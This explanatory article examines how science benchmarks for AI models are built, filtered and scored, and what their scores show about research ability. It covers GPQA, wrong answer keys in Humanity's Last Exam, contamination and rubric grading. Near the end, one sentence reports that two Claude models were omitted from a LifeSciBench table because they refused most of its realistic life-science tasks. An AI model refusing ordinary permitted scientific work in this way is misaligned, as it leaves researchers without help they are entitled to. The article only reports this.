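# Science benchmarks and the research ability of AI models

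## What a science benchmark is and what its score is taken to show

A science benchmark is a fixed set of scientific tasks and a scoring rule that people use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) models. These are mostly large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Many science benchmarks consist of exam-style questions, which are self-contained and have short, known answers, so a computer can mark a model's responses right or wrong. Others set research tasks, which are tasks a scientist does during a project, such as finding a paper, analysing a dataset or planning an experiment.

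Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and people often treat a high score on a hard science exam as evidence that the model can do research. Kearns (2025) observed in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the same as capabilities. Research ability includes choosing a question, finding evidence, designing and running tests, interpreting the results and reporting them accurately. Whether an exam score supports a conclusion about all of these is a measurement problem, and psychologists developed much of the vocabulary for it in the 1950s.

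### One question, from prompt to score

GPQA is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, with a widely used subset of 198 questions called GPQA Diamond. Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, a page in an open library of benchmark code, includes this example. Two quantum states have lifetimes of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds. Which energy difference would let an observer clearly tell them apart: 10⁻⁴, 10⁻¹¹, 10⁻⁸ or 10⁻⁹ electronvolts?

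The evaluator's software sends the model the question, the four options and an instruction to reply with the word ANSWER and a letter from A to D. Solving the problem takes one relation from quantum mechanics, which is that the energy of a state lasting for a time τ is uncertain by roughly ħ/τ, where ħ, the reduced Planck constant, is about 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ electronvolt-seconds. The energy of the shorter-lived state is therefore uncertain by about 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts, and that of the longer-lived state by a tenth as much. Levels closer together than the larger uncertainty blur into each other, which rules out every option except 10⁻⁴.

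For a four-option multiple-choice question, a short program then finds the letter in the model's reply and compares it with the answer key. A match earns one point and anything else earns none, however good the reasoning. The score is the percentage of questions answered correctly, and random guessing would yield about 25%. Free-text answers need another marking step. For *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of very hard expert questions, a second AI model, known as a model judge, extracted the final answer and checked it against the key. It was told not to attempt the problem itself.

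Even a multiple-choice benchmark can be run in different ways. *Why benchmarking is hard*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, compares four public implementations of GPQA Diamond and finds that no two word the prompt identically. It also reports that one model's average ranged from 74% to 80% as the prompt and randomness setting varied, a spread that could be due to chance. With 198 questions, a score near 75% has a standard error of about three percentage points.

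A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, lists a best GPQA Diamond score of 96.3%, by GPT-6 Astra, and the next model scores 95.3%, a difference of two questions. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, used a stricter working test based on the whole field, excluding any benchmark on which the normalised gap between the top model and the median model fell below 0.05.

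A high score can also come from contamination, which is a model's exposure to a benchmark's questions or answers. This can happen during training, if the training text includes the questions, or during the test, if the model can search the web. Epoch AI's staff warn that such a search may turn up the original dataset or a site that has copied parts of it.

The energy-level question takes one message and one reply, but a model with web access can be tested as an agent. An agent is an AI model that acts over many steps, calling tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter and reading the results before it goes on. The software that gives the model its instructions, tools and memory is called the harness (or scaffold, in some papers). An agent's score depends on both the model and the harness. Epoch AI reports that on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, switching only the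 harness changed the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

### Where the question sits in a research project

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete discovery cycle as selecting a problem worth pursuing, forming and revising hypotheses, designing and carrying out experiments, and communicating the results. Its running example is the search for a solid electrolyte, a material that would carry ions through a battery in place of a liquid. The table compares the steps of such a project with the energy-level question.

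| Step | In the electrolyte project | In the exam question |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the problem | Decide whether conductivity, stability or ease of manufacture is the real bottleneck | Absent: the problem arrives ready-made |
| Find evidence | Search the literature; learn which materials other groups tried and quietly dropped | Absent, apart from recalling one formula |
| Form a hypothesis | Propose a material, or a mechanism by which the ions move | Absent: the prompt supplies four candidates |
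| Design a test | Choose simulations, a synthesis route and a measurement | Absent |
| Run the test | Make the material and measure it | Absent |
| Interpret the result | Judge whether an odd reading refutes the mechanism or comes from the shape of the sample | Partly present: apply a known relation to clean numbers |
| Report | State what the data support, and how firmly | Absent: one letter |

The energy-level problem covers only part of one of the table's seven rows. That count somewhat understates the problem's relevance, because a researcher uses remembered physics and correct inference at nearly every step of a project. A model that could not solve it would be a poor choice for interpreting spectra. But the table doesn't show whether a model that can solve it can also do the rest.

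### Construct validity and predictive validity

In the early 1950s a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what the makers of a psychological test should investigate before publishing it. Some tests had an obvious standard to check against, but personality tests often had none. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) set out how to validate a test without such a standard.

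Predictive validity is the degree to which a test score predicts performance on something outside the test. To study it, an investigator gives the test, later obtains an independent measure of the outcome of interest, and computes the correlation. The content of the test need not matter. An employer may have no interest in whether workers can manipulate blocks, and still use a block test because its scores predict something useful. (Cronbach and Meehl spoke of concurrent validity when both measurements happen at about the same time, a difference of little weight for a model that stays fixed between tests.)

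Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. "Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" defines a construct as a postulated attribute of people that test performance is assumed to reflect, such as "ability to plan experiments". The paper gives the example of an imaginary test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The correlation is enough to show how well the test predicts sweating. Claiming that the test measures proneness to anxiety takes more evidence, because a critic could reply that it measures academic ambition. A correlation of 0.68 with an established anxiety scale would support the claim, and negligible correlations with social class and career aims would count against the critic's explanation.

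The same logic can roughly bound how much of the variation in scores reflects the construct. Suppose a test of creativity correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which by definition has nothing to do with creativity. Squaring the correlation gives the shared variance, so at least 16% of the reliable variation in scores is irrelevant. If the test also correlates 0.60 with performance on a relevant laboratory problem, then, tentatively, at least 36% is relevant. The share that reflects creativity is then between 36% and 84%.

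Cronbach and Meehl's discussion of coaching also applies to contamination and to training on exam-like material. If coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork as well as their test scores, the test remains a valid measure of intellectual functioning, but if only the scores rise, it was a poor measure. Their general rule was "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." On this view, "valid" and "invalid" describe particular conclusions drawn from a GPQA score rather than GPQA itself.

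### From answers to ability to research

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, apply that rule to AI. Imagine a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. One might conclude that it can also solve textbook problems in linear algebra, or that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert. The evidence is the same in both cases, but the second conclusion lies much further from it and so needs much stronger support. For science exams the corresponding chain has three statements:

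1. The model answered these questions correctly.
2. The model has the ability that the questions were meant to test, such as scientific reasoning.
3. The model can do research.

Contamination checks, audits of the answer key and repeated runs help show whether a benchmark score means what it appears to mean. Construct validity concerns whether correct answers reflect the ability being tested. Evidence about it includes whether the questions cover the full ability or, in the words of *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), "only an easily measurable subset", and whether scores agree with other tests of the same ability and diverge from tests of different ones. Inferring that a model can do research because it has this ability requires evidence from outside the exam, such as scores on research tasks, laboratory results and new discoveries. A study that correlates exam scores directly with such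 outcomes tests predictive validity and doesn't need to establish which ability the exam measures. If the prediction fails, though, the failure doesn't show whether the exam mismeasured the ability or the ability doesn't carry over to research.

Desai and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on whether ability can be inferred from benchmark answers. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of which tested capability and the rest safety. If "knowledge" and "reasoning" were distinct abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should rank models more alike than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do, but often they did not. The team also tried to predict individual answers, first using one ability score per model for a pair of benchmarks, then using a separate score for each benchmark. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, separate scores improved prediction by only 0.011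 when one benchmark tested knowledge and the other reasoning, and by 0.016 when both tested reasoning. The capability benchmarks seem to measure something general, even when they are labeled as tests of different abilities.

Kearns found that the dominant common factor behind scores on a public leaderboard appeared to be a stand-in for model size. In a group of benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal of harmful requests, Desai and colleagues found that a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings more strongly than a shared concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). So a label such as "scientific reasoning" is a weaker guide to what a score reflects than a reader would assume.

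There is less evidence on whether benchmark scores predict research ability. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, which Keller, Steed and Bergman wrote for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, lists among its open questions how well measures of general problem-solving predict performance on specific tasks.

### The review of 445 benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines how carefully researchers build benchmarks. The review began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model, checked against human labels on 50 papers, cut them to 522. From these, 29 expert reviewers kept 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark. They coded each paper for its phenomenon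 (the ability the benchmark is meant to measure), task, metric and claim. In GSM8K, for instance, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer.

The review reports weaknesses separately for each element of a benchmark and gives no overall rate of mismatch, though nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one area. While 78.2% of papers defined the ability they meant to test, 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, while 36.9% used representative ones, for which the review's example is exam-style science questions. Some benchmarks relied on data that was easy to get, 12.3% wholly and another 27.0% in part. Borrowed questions can have unnoticed limitations. For example, an exam that forbids calculators uses numbers chosen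 for easy arithmetic, so it cannot show how a model handles awkward ones. To score answers, 81.3% of benchmarks used exact matching at least partly, and only 16.0% reported any uncertainty estimate or statistical test.

About half the papers, 53.4%, gave evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to. Evidence from outside the benchmark was much rarer. In the reviewers' raw counts, 23 papers compared results with a more realistic setting, 119 had a benchmark that was itself realistic, and 308 had neither. Yet 435 papers kept their claims within the scope of their own definitions and only 18 went beyond it, which suggests that benchmark makers seldom overclaim by their own standards. The looseness is in the definitions and the choice of tasks, and some of the overstatement probably happens later, when other people cite the score. Bean and colleagues' assessment of GSM8K fits that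 pattern. They call it generally valid for grade-school maths questions and ask for more clarity where readers extend it to logical reasoning.

The percentages are uncertain, partly because two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed moderately (0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The sample also leaves out benchmarks published in specialist journals or released by companies without peer review, and it covers every kind of language-model test, so the rates for science exams could differ.

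### The case for exams and the case against

Supporters of hard exams can argue that they take little time to run. In the Inspect Evals report, a full pass through GPQA Diamond took one model about two minutes and another 70. Anyone with access to a model can repeat the run, and Epoch AI found that developers' published GPQA Diamond scores match independent ones. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, describes automatic marking as scalable and consistent in its guidance for outside testers in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Work by Desai and colleagues suggests that exam scores also reflect general ability, which ought to help with research. Salaudeen and colleagues, who are critical of sweeping claims, accept that methods which raise scores across several benchmarks have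 tended to help on new real-world tasks too.

Critics focus on the table's empty rows. Bisht and colleagues argue that choosing a problem takes judgement that is hard to specify formally, and that much laboratory knowledge is never published, such as which reagents vary between suppliers, which published recipes need unwritten adjustments and which approaches failed. A question with a known answer cannot easily test this judgement or knowledge. They limit the argument to the natural sciences because a proof checker can check mathematical work within seconds. Real requests also differ from exam questions. For *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) drew 178 requests from users of a scientific agent, 125 of which came with files attached. Such requests often state the goal only partly and typically have no validated answer. They still regard exams as the right tool for the property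 exams measure. The government network's guide adds that deciding to automate marking can itself lead evaluators to favour whatever a machine can score.

Much of the disagreement is about how models differ in the research skills that exams omit, such as finding evidence and handling messy data. If the models that do best on exams are also the best at these skills, an exam can rank models correctly for research without testing those skills. If the skills vary independently of exam performance, the ranking will be misleading. Even a correct ranking would not settle the third statement in the chain, because the highest-ranked model may be unable to finish a project.

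## How hard exam questions are written, filtered and checked

GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam both consist of hard questions with short answers, but they tested for difficulty differently. GPQA had people try the questions. Humanity's Last Exam had AI models try them and rejected those the models got right. This method finds questions that models fail, but it also raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys, which changes what a score on the exam can mean.

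### GPQA: trying the questions on people

David Rein and colleagues released GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) in November 2023. Experts wrote its 448 questions, and two groups of people then tried to answer them. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises the results. People who held or were studying for a PhD in the question's field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognised in retrospect. The questions are "Google-proof" in the sense that highly skilled people from other fields scored only 34%, about nine points above guessing, despite free use of the web and an average of more than 30 minutes a question.

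An answer key is probably right if independent experts reach the same answer, and a question probably needs specialist knowledge if capable non-experts get it wrong. For each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, two expert validators answered correctly and most of the non-experts did not.

Models soon overtook the experts on GPQA. GPT-4 scored 39% when the test came out, against an expert baseline of 70%, and two years later GPT-5.2 scored 92%, according to *FrontierScience* (2026), the paper for a newer benchmark that includes research tasks. In October 2026 Epoch AI measured 96.4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, about the same as the 96.3% that Artificial Analysis lists for GPT-6 Astra. Vals AI has archived its *GPQA Diamond* (2026) page and stopped running the test on new models because scores were saturated, with its top three models between 94.7% and 95.45%.

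Leading models may be missing their last few points on GPQA Diamond because some of the questions are unreliable. Experts reviewed the benchmark for *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a dataset of solutions containing errors, and marked seven of the 198 questions as unreliable because they disagreed with the question writers. For several of these, an original validator had already expressed doubt. A model that matched the answer key on every question except those seven would score 191 out of 198, or 96.5%, almost exactly what the leading models score. That could be a coincidence, since a model can miss a sound question or match a doubtful key. Still, a gap of one or two questions between leading models is now very weak evidence that one is better.

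*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a statistical search for answer keys that may be wrong, based on which models choose which answers. On six of the 165 GPQA Diamond questions it covered, weaker models answered almost at random while stronger ones converged on an option other than the key. Either a wrong key or a well-made wrong option that tempts anyone with partial knowledge would produce this pattern, and the paper leans towards the second explanation.

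### Humanity's Last Exam: trying the questions on models

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, built an exam by asking experts around the world for questions that the best models could not answer. They offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions, $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship to anyone with an accepted question. Nearly 1,000 people at more than 500 institutions contributed (Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and HLE Contributors Consortium, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, *Nature*, 2026).

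Each submission needed a question, an answer, a worked solution and the writer's name and affiliation. The rules banned open-ended questions. The answer had to be short and unambiguous, and a simple web search was not supposed to turn it up. Writers could draw on their own unpublished research. In one published example, the answer is the number of paired tendons that a particular small bone in a hummingbird supports.

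Before anyone could submit a question, several models tried to answer it: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus o1-mini and o1-preview if the question had no image. A short-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question could still pass if one model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess. If a model reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged the writer to adjust the question, for instance by changing the number of options. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed.

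Reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant fields then assessed the questions in two rounds. In the first, each question received one to three reviews, mainly to help its writer improve it. In the second, organisers and reviewers chose the final set from the questions rated good or outstanding. The first public release had 3,000 questions, according to Scale AI, and the final public set has 2,500. Reviewers concentrated on whether a question met the guidelines. The organisers did not expect them to verify every worked solution in full, because many submissions were so specialised.

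Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam. Biology and medicine account for 11%, physics for 9% and chemistry for 7%, so the natural sciences come to just over a quarter. Computer science and AI account for 10%, engineering for 4%, and the humanities, social sciences and other subjects for the remaining 18%. An overall score therefore depends more on mathematics than on physics, chemistry and biology combined, even when a developer cites it as evidence of scientific ability.

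At launch, the four main models used to filter the questions scored between 2.7% and 8.0%. The makers acknowledge that these scores were low partly because the filter had removed most of the questions these models could answer. The models still scored above zero because a model can give different answers to the same question on different tries. DeepSeek R1, which was not used in the filtering, scored only 8.5% on the text-only questions, so the questions were not hard only for the models used to filter them.

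The makers of Humanity's Last Exam thought it plausible that a model would pass 50% by the end of 2025. That was slightly early, as the record in February 2026 was 48.4%, set by Gemini 3 Deep Think, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026). Artificial Analysis's *Humanity's Last Exam* page lists 55.5% for Claude Fable 5 and 54.9% for Claude Opus 5, and newer models have probably scored higher. Such figures are easy to compare wrongly because, according to Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*, people often mix scores for the full exam with scores for the text-only part, and many leaderboards leave out models that use tools.

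### Why the filter concentrates wrong keys

A model's answer can be marked wrong because the question is hard or because the answer key is wrong, and the filter keeps the question in either case. A good model's answer will usually differ from a wrong key, so the filter keeps nearly every question with a wrong key while removing most of the sound ones.

To illustrate the size of the effect with invented numbers, suppose writers submit 1,000 questions and 5% have wrong answer keys. Suppose the models match the key on 80% of the questions with correct keys and 2% of those with wrong keys.

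| | Sound key | Wrong key |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 950 | 50 |
| Rejected because a model matched the key | 760 | 1 |
| Survive the filter | 190 | 49 |

Of the 239 survivors, 49 have wrong keys, which is 20.5%. The filter has quadrupled the error rate although no writer did anything dishonest and no one made a new mistake. In general, if a share *w* of submissions have wrong keys, and models match the key on a share *s* of sound questions and a share *b* of wrong-key questions, the share of wrong keys among the survivors is

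*w*(1 − *b*) / [*w*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *w*)(1 − *s*)].

Better filter models increase the share of bad questions in the exam. If the models could answer 95% of the sound questions instead of 80%, only about 48 sound questions would remain with the 49 bad ones, and about half the exam's questions would be bad. So an exam built this way needs more careful checking as models improve, but its questions also become harder to check.

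GPQA Diamond's expert test has the opposite effect, because a question with a wrong answer key gets in only if two experts independently make the same mistake as the writer. That should be rare unless the mistake is common in the field. The reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam could have provided the same check by solving each question without seeing the answer, but that would have taken far more work than the review they were asked to do.

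### What the audits found

FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for scientific research, published the first large audit of Humanity's Last Exam in July 2025. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes how the team used independent experts and a literature-searching agent called Crow to compare the official answers to the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions with published research. Peer-reviewed evidence directly contradicted 29 ± 3.7% of the answers and supported about half, while about a fifth depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse also released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

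One of the disputed questions asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer is oganesson, of which physicists have made only a handful of atoms. The auditors objected that oganesson is predicted to be a solid, that some chemists doubt it would behave as a noble gas, and that published tables of the Earth's noble gases leave it out. They blamed trick questions like this on the incentive to write questions that models get wrong.

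As their own check before release, the exam's makers recruited students from leading American universities to solve a seemingly random sample of 200 questions in full. They used the errors to find and fix similar questions elsewhere in the exam, then repeated the exercise on another 200.

 

After the second round, the estimated disagreement rate was 15.4% for the public set across all subjects. Following the FutureHouse audit, the organisers also ran a targeted review of a subset covering biology, chemistry and health, and found disagreement on about 18% of questions. They counted a question as disputed only after several reviewers had looked at it. If one dissenting expert were enough, the figure for the same subset would be 25%, close to FutureHouse's 29%. The rule for counting disputes may therefore explain much of the gap between 18% and 29%.

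The makers give three reasons for preferring the stricter rule. In several cases, one reviewer knew of evidence the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper, that showed the answer was right. Some questions rest on a contributor's own experiments, which a literature search cannot confirm. Some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible of the options, whereas outside reviewers looked for evidence for the answer on its own. These are fair objections to treating every conflict with the literature as an error. However, nobody outside the contributor's laboratory can check the answers that rest on private experiments.

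In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba, which also develops the Qwen models, reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts first judged each question along with its answer and worked solution. Several AI models attempted each question eight times, and Alibaba's own experts made the final decision. They passed 668 questions unchanged. For questions that looked repairable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections and a final reviewer chose one or combined them, which produced 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 remain uncertain because the project lacked the sources or expertise to settle them.

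Some of the 1,143 repairs changed only the worked solution, which is not used in scoring, so the number of wrong answer keys is smaller. When the answer was at fault, the most common problem in every field was that it was incorrect, rather than incomplete, vague or badly formatted. Faults in the questions varied more by field. Garbled notation accounted for 94.6% of them in computer science, and ambiguous or contradictory wording for 57.1% in physics.

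One repaired question is about speculative decoding, a technique in which one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. It asks how often the second model accepts the draft if the two models are identical. The original answer key gave a rate below 1, on the grounds that graphics chips introduce small rounding differences. The algorithm's formula gives exactly 1, so a model that correctly applied the formula would have been marked wrong.

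### What wrong keys do to a score

Zhai and colleagues tested models on the text-only questions before and after the repairs. The table gives the percentage correct for six of the models. In the table, "repaired questions" are only those in which the question or the answer changed.

| Model | Whole exam, before | Whole exam, after | Repaired questions, before | Repaired questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
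| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

Dividing a model's gain on the whole exam by its gain on the repaired questions gives a rough estimate of the share of questions the repairs affected. The result is about 26% for five of the six models and 29% for DeepSeek V3.2, so roughly a quarter of the text-only exam had a fault that could change a score.

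By the same arithmetic, GPT-5.2 got about 40% on the questions that the team left alone, and Grok 4.1 about 24%. Both did much better on the repaired questions, with 52.5% and 43.1%. This fits the filtering argument, because a question with a wrong key can pass the filter without being hard, and models can answer it once the key is corrected. Another possible explanation is that the team's use of model answers as evidence during the checking and repairs pulled some corrections towards answers that models tend to give.

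The order of the six models stayed the same, but the distances between them changed. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 fell from 7.1 points to 4.9, while DeepSeek V3.2's lead over Grok 4.1 grew from 5.0 to 7.4. The faults had also made models look more overconfident than they were. On the repaired questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error, the mismatch between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy, fell from 63 to 28.

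Wrong answer keys also limit the score a model can reach. If a share *e* of the keys are wrong, a model that answers a share *p* of the sound questions correctly and matches a share *q* of the wrong keys will score *p*(1 − *e*) + *qe*. In the invented example above, with 20.5% wrong keys and a 2% chance of matching one, a model that always gave the true answer would score about 80%. If the makers' 15.4% disagreement rate were the true error rate, a model that never matched a wrong key could score at most 84.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, and one that scored 55.5% would have answered about 66% of the sound questions correctly. The FutureHouse figure would put the maximum score on the chemistry and biology questions near 71%. Live Science gives a score of around 90% for human experts in their own fields, which is hard to reconcile with experts disputing 15% of the answers.

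A score well above the ceiling would be a warning sign. A model can only score that high by reproducing the exam's mistakes, either because it shares the question writers' misconceptions or because it has seen the answer key.

### Contamination and private questions

Anyone can download the public questions of Humanity's Last Exam with their answers, and copies can end up in the training text that developers collect from the web. A model may then recall an answer that it could not have worked out. Developers can also cause a milder version of this problem without copying any questions, by choosing training methods and material based on what raises the score.

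The makers list separately the models released after the exam, because their builders had access to the questions. Access does not guarantee a high score. Claude 4 Sonnet came out after the exam and scored 7.8%, about the same as the best models at launch. But the later rise from 8% to more than 50% could reflect both real improvement and some exposure to the questions, and the public scores are not enough to separate the two.

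The usual defence is to keep some questions private. The exam's makers held back one set and later built a second from thousands of late submissions. If a model does much better on the public questions than on private ones of equal difficulty, it has probably learned something specific to the public set. This comparison works only if the two sets are alike, including in the share of questions with wrong answer keys. An evaluator also has to send the private questions to the developer's computers if the model runs only there.

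Keeping questions private also prevents outsiders from checking them. FutureHouse and Alibaba could find errors in Humanity's Last Exam because its questions were public. The exam's makers are responding to the errors with HLE-Rolling, a version they plan to update with corrections and new questions, so that researchers can move to it once models approach the original exam's ceiling.

Keeping the questions private can stop a model from memorising the answers, but it doesn't keep an exam useful for long, because models still get better at the questions. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of 60 language-model benchmarks, found that private test sets had little effect on saturation.

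### What the makers say the exam is for

The 2025 preprint *Humanity's Last Exam* describes the exam as the "final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind". The abstract of the *Nature* version drops the word "final". The exam's makers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, write that high accuracy would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended, verifiable questions, but "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities". They describe the exam as a focused measure of technical knowledge and reasoning, and hope it will hasten the move to more open-ended tests.

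The exam's makers never claimed that it covers most of research, which is a reasonable defence against the criticism that it doesn't. The defence is weaker against the audits, because even a test of closed-answer knowledge needs correct answers, and the makers' own reviewers disputed nearly one in five of the answers in biology and chemistry.

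## How open-ended research answers are scored

An answer key works for GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam because their questions have short, fixed answers. Research tasks often have several good answers, or one that scientists could word in many ways. Benchmark makers score these tasks with rubrics (lists of criteria, each worth points), AI models that act as judges, and programs that test whether a design works. It gets harder to tell whether a score is right as the answers become more open-ended.

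### Matching an answer to a key

Multiple choice leaves the least to the marker, but lucky guesses inflate the score. The usual correction assumes that a test-taker knows the answer to a share *c* of the questions and picks at random among *k* options on the rest. The observed score is then *s* = *c* + (1 − *c*)/*k*, which gives

*c* = (*s* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*).

Correcting for guessing among GPQA's four options lowers the experts' score from 65% to about 53%, and the skilled non-experts' from 34% to 12%. The correction doesn't account for partial knowledge. Someone who can always rule out two of the four options will score about 50% by guessing between the other two, but the correction gives them 33%, as if they knew only a third of the answers.

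Open-ended questions avoid the clues that multiple-choice options can give. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) shows that models can often pick the correct answer on popular multiple-choice benchmarks from the options alone.

Removing the options solves that problem. A program can then compare the model's answer with the answer key, usually allowing some tolerance for numbers. This works well for a quantity or the name of a gene, but a strict program will reject "500 micromolar" if the key has "0.5 millimolar". Humanity's Last Exam instead used a model to compare each response with the key. When the answer-matching study tested this method, even small recent models agreed with human markers about as well as the markers agreed with each other. The rankings of several models changed significantly when the models had to answer without options.

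The same study found that a model judge with no reference answer agreed poorly with human marking. Many research tasks have no reference answer, so model judges may be unreliable for scoring them. Where a reference answer exists, matching responses against it cannot give credit for a sound method with a mistake in the last step, or for a good answer that the question's writer did not think of.

### Programs that test a design

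For some tasks with many right answers, a program can check whether a proposed answer works. Molecular cloning, in which biologists cut and join pieces of DNA to make a new construct, suits this approach because known rules determine which pieces will join. *BenchBench-Cloning* (Sivakumar and Ciaccia, 2026) has 65 tasks built from sequence records, laboratory notebooks and published studies. In 50 of them, an agent writes a protocol for making a specified construct, which the benchmark runs in a cloning simulator. On the whole benchmark, GPT-6 Astra scored 30.6%, and the seven other systems scored between 8.6% and 22.2%. The biology benchmark *LABBench2* (2026) also uses checking programs for its cloning tasks.

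Such a program can accept a design that nobody anticipated, and fluent writing does not affect the score it gives. But it can only apply the rules written into it. A cloning simulator, for example, can check that the pieces join in the right order but not whether the construct is worth making. In the other 15 BenchBench-Cloning tasks, the agent must work out which constructs a scientific aim requires. For these tasks, Sivakumar and Ciaccia add a rubric and a model judge to the fixed checks where needed.

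### LifeSciBench: a rubric for every task

A rubric can cover work that no program can check, such as a critique of someone else's experiment. The research tasks in FrontierScience each have a ten-point rubric. The rubrics in LifeSciBench, which OpenAI and Tacit Labs released in June 2026, are far more detailed. Liu, Ho and colleagues report in *LifeSciBench* that 173 scientists wrote its 750 tasks. All the scientists had PhDs and at least two years' experience in the biotechnology or pharmaceutical industry.

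Each task is written like a request to a knowledgeable colleague, and 53% of them require the model to use at least one file, such as a gel image, a spreadsheet or raw sequencing data. The model receives the task once, may browse the web, and gives one final response. The rubrics contain 19,020 criteria, about 25 per task. Under the rubric-writing rules, each criterion should cover a single claim, calculation, decision or constraint, and a grader should be able to tell from the response alone whether it is met. The grader judges each criterion separately, and the score is the points earned divided by the points available.

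Every task went through at least two rounds of expert review and needed either a verifiable answer or at least 90% agreement among experts in the field. A separate group of 453 reviewers, nearly all with doctorates, then assessed the tasks. In 98.3% of their ratings, the reviewers agreed that the tasks reflected realistic work, and in 96.5% they agreed that the tasks were scientifically grounded.

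This is good evidence about the tasks, but it doesn't show that the grader marks responses as an expert would. Liu and colleagues say that independent experts scored a sample of responses with the same rubrics, but the text doesn't give the results.

LifeSciBench's two main measures are the mean score, which gives partial credit, and the pass rate, which is the share of tasks on which a response earned at least 70% of the points. GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model for the life sciences, did best of five models, with a mean score of 0.576 and a pass rate of 36.1%. GPT-5.5 followed with 0.519 and 25.7%, and Grok 4.3 came last with 0.399 and 13.0%.

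A model's mean score does not show how many tasks it completes. A model could average 57.6% by earning 57.6% of the points on every task and passing none, or by earning full marks on 57.6% of tasks and nothing on the rest. GPT-Rosalind falls between these extremes. On 109 tasks, it earned at least half the points on average but passed less than 20% of the time.

GPT-Rosalind failed more often on tasks that needed exact work. It passed 45.1% of text-only tasks but 28.1% of those with files or web links. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) reports that the model passed 14.8% of tasks with numeric answers and 24.0% of those that required a DNA sequence, a chemical structure or similar. OpenAI suggests that stricter marking may partly explain the lower pass rates, because a small calculation or formatting error can push a response below the pass mark.

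Similarly, GPT-Rosalind led GPT-5.5 by 0.086 on criteria about explaining mechanisms, but by only 0.001 on criteria about producing a construct. GPT-Rosalind may really have improved more at explanation than at exact construction, but the grader may also give credit more readily for a plausible explanation than for a sequence.

The score table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* includes newer models, with 60.3% for GPT-6 Astra and 59.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but doesn't label the figures as mean scores or pass rates. Progress since GPT-Rosalind has been slight if they are mean scores and large if they are pass rates. A footnote calls the test "LifeSciBench Gold v1", so the set of tasks may have changed. OpenAI left out Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 because they refused most of the questions.

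OpenAI has a stake in these results because it designed LifeSciBench to measure and improve its own model, as it says in *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind*. Brueckner and colleagues say the company has published a report with example tasks rather than the full set. Outsiders therefore cannot audit the rubrics as FutureHouse and Alibaba audited the answers in Humanity's Last Exam.

### What it takes to pass a task

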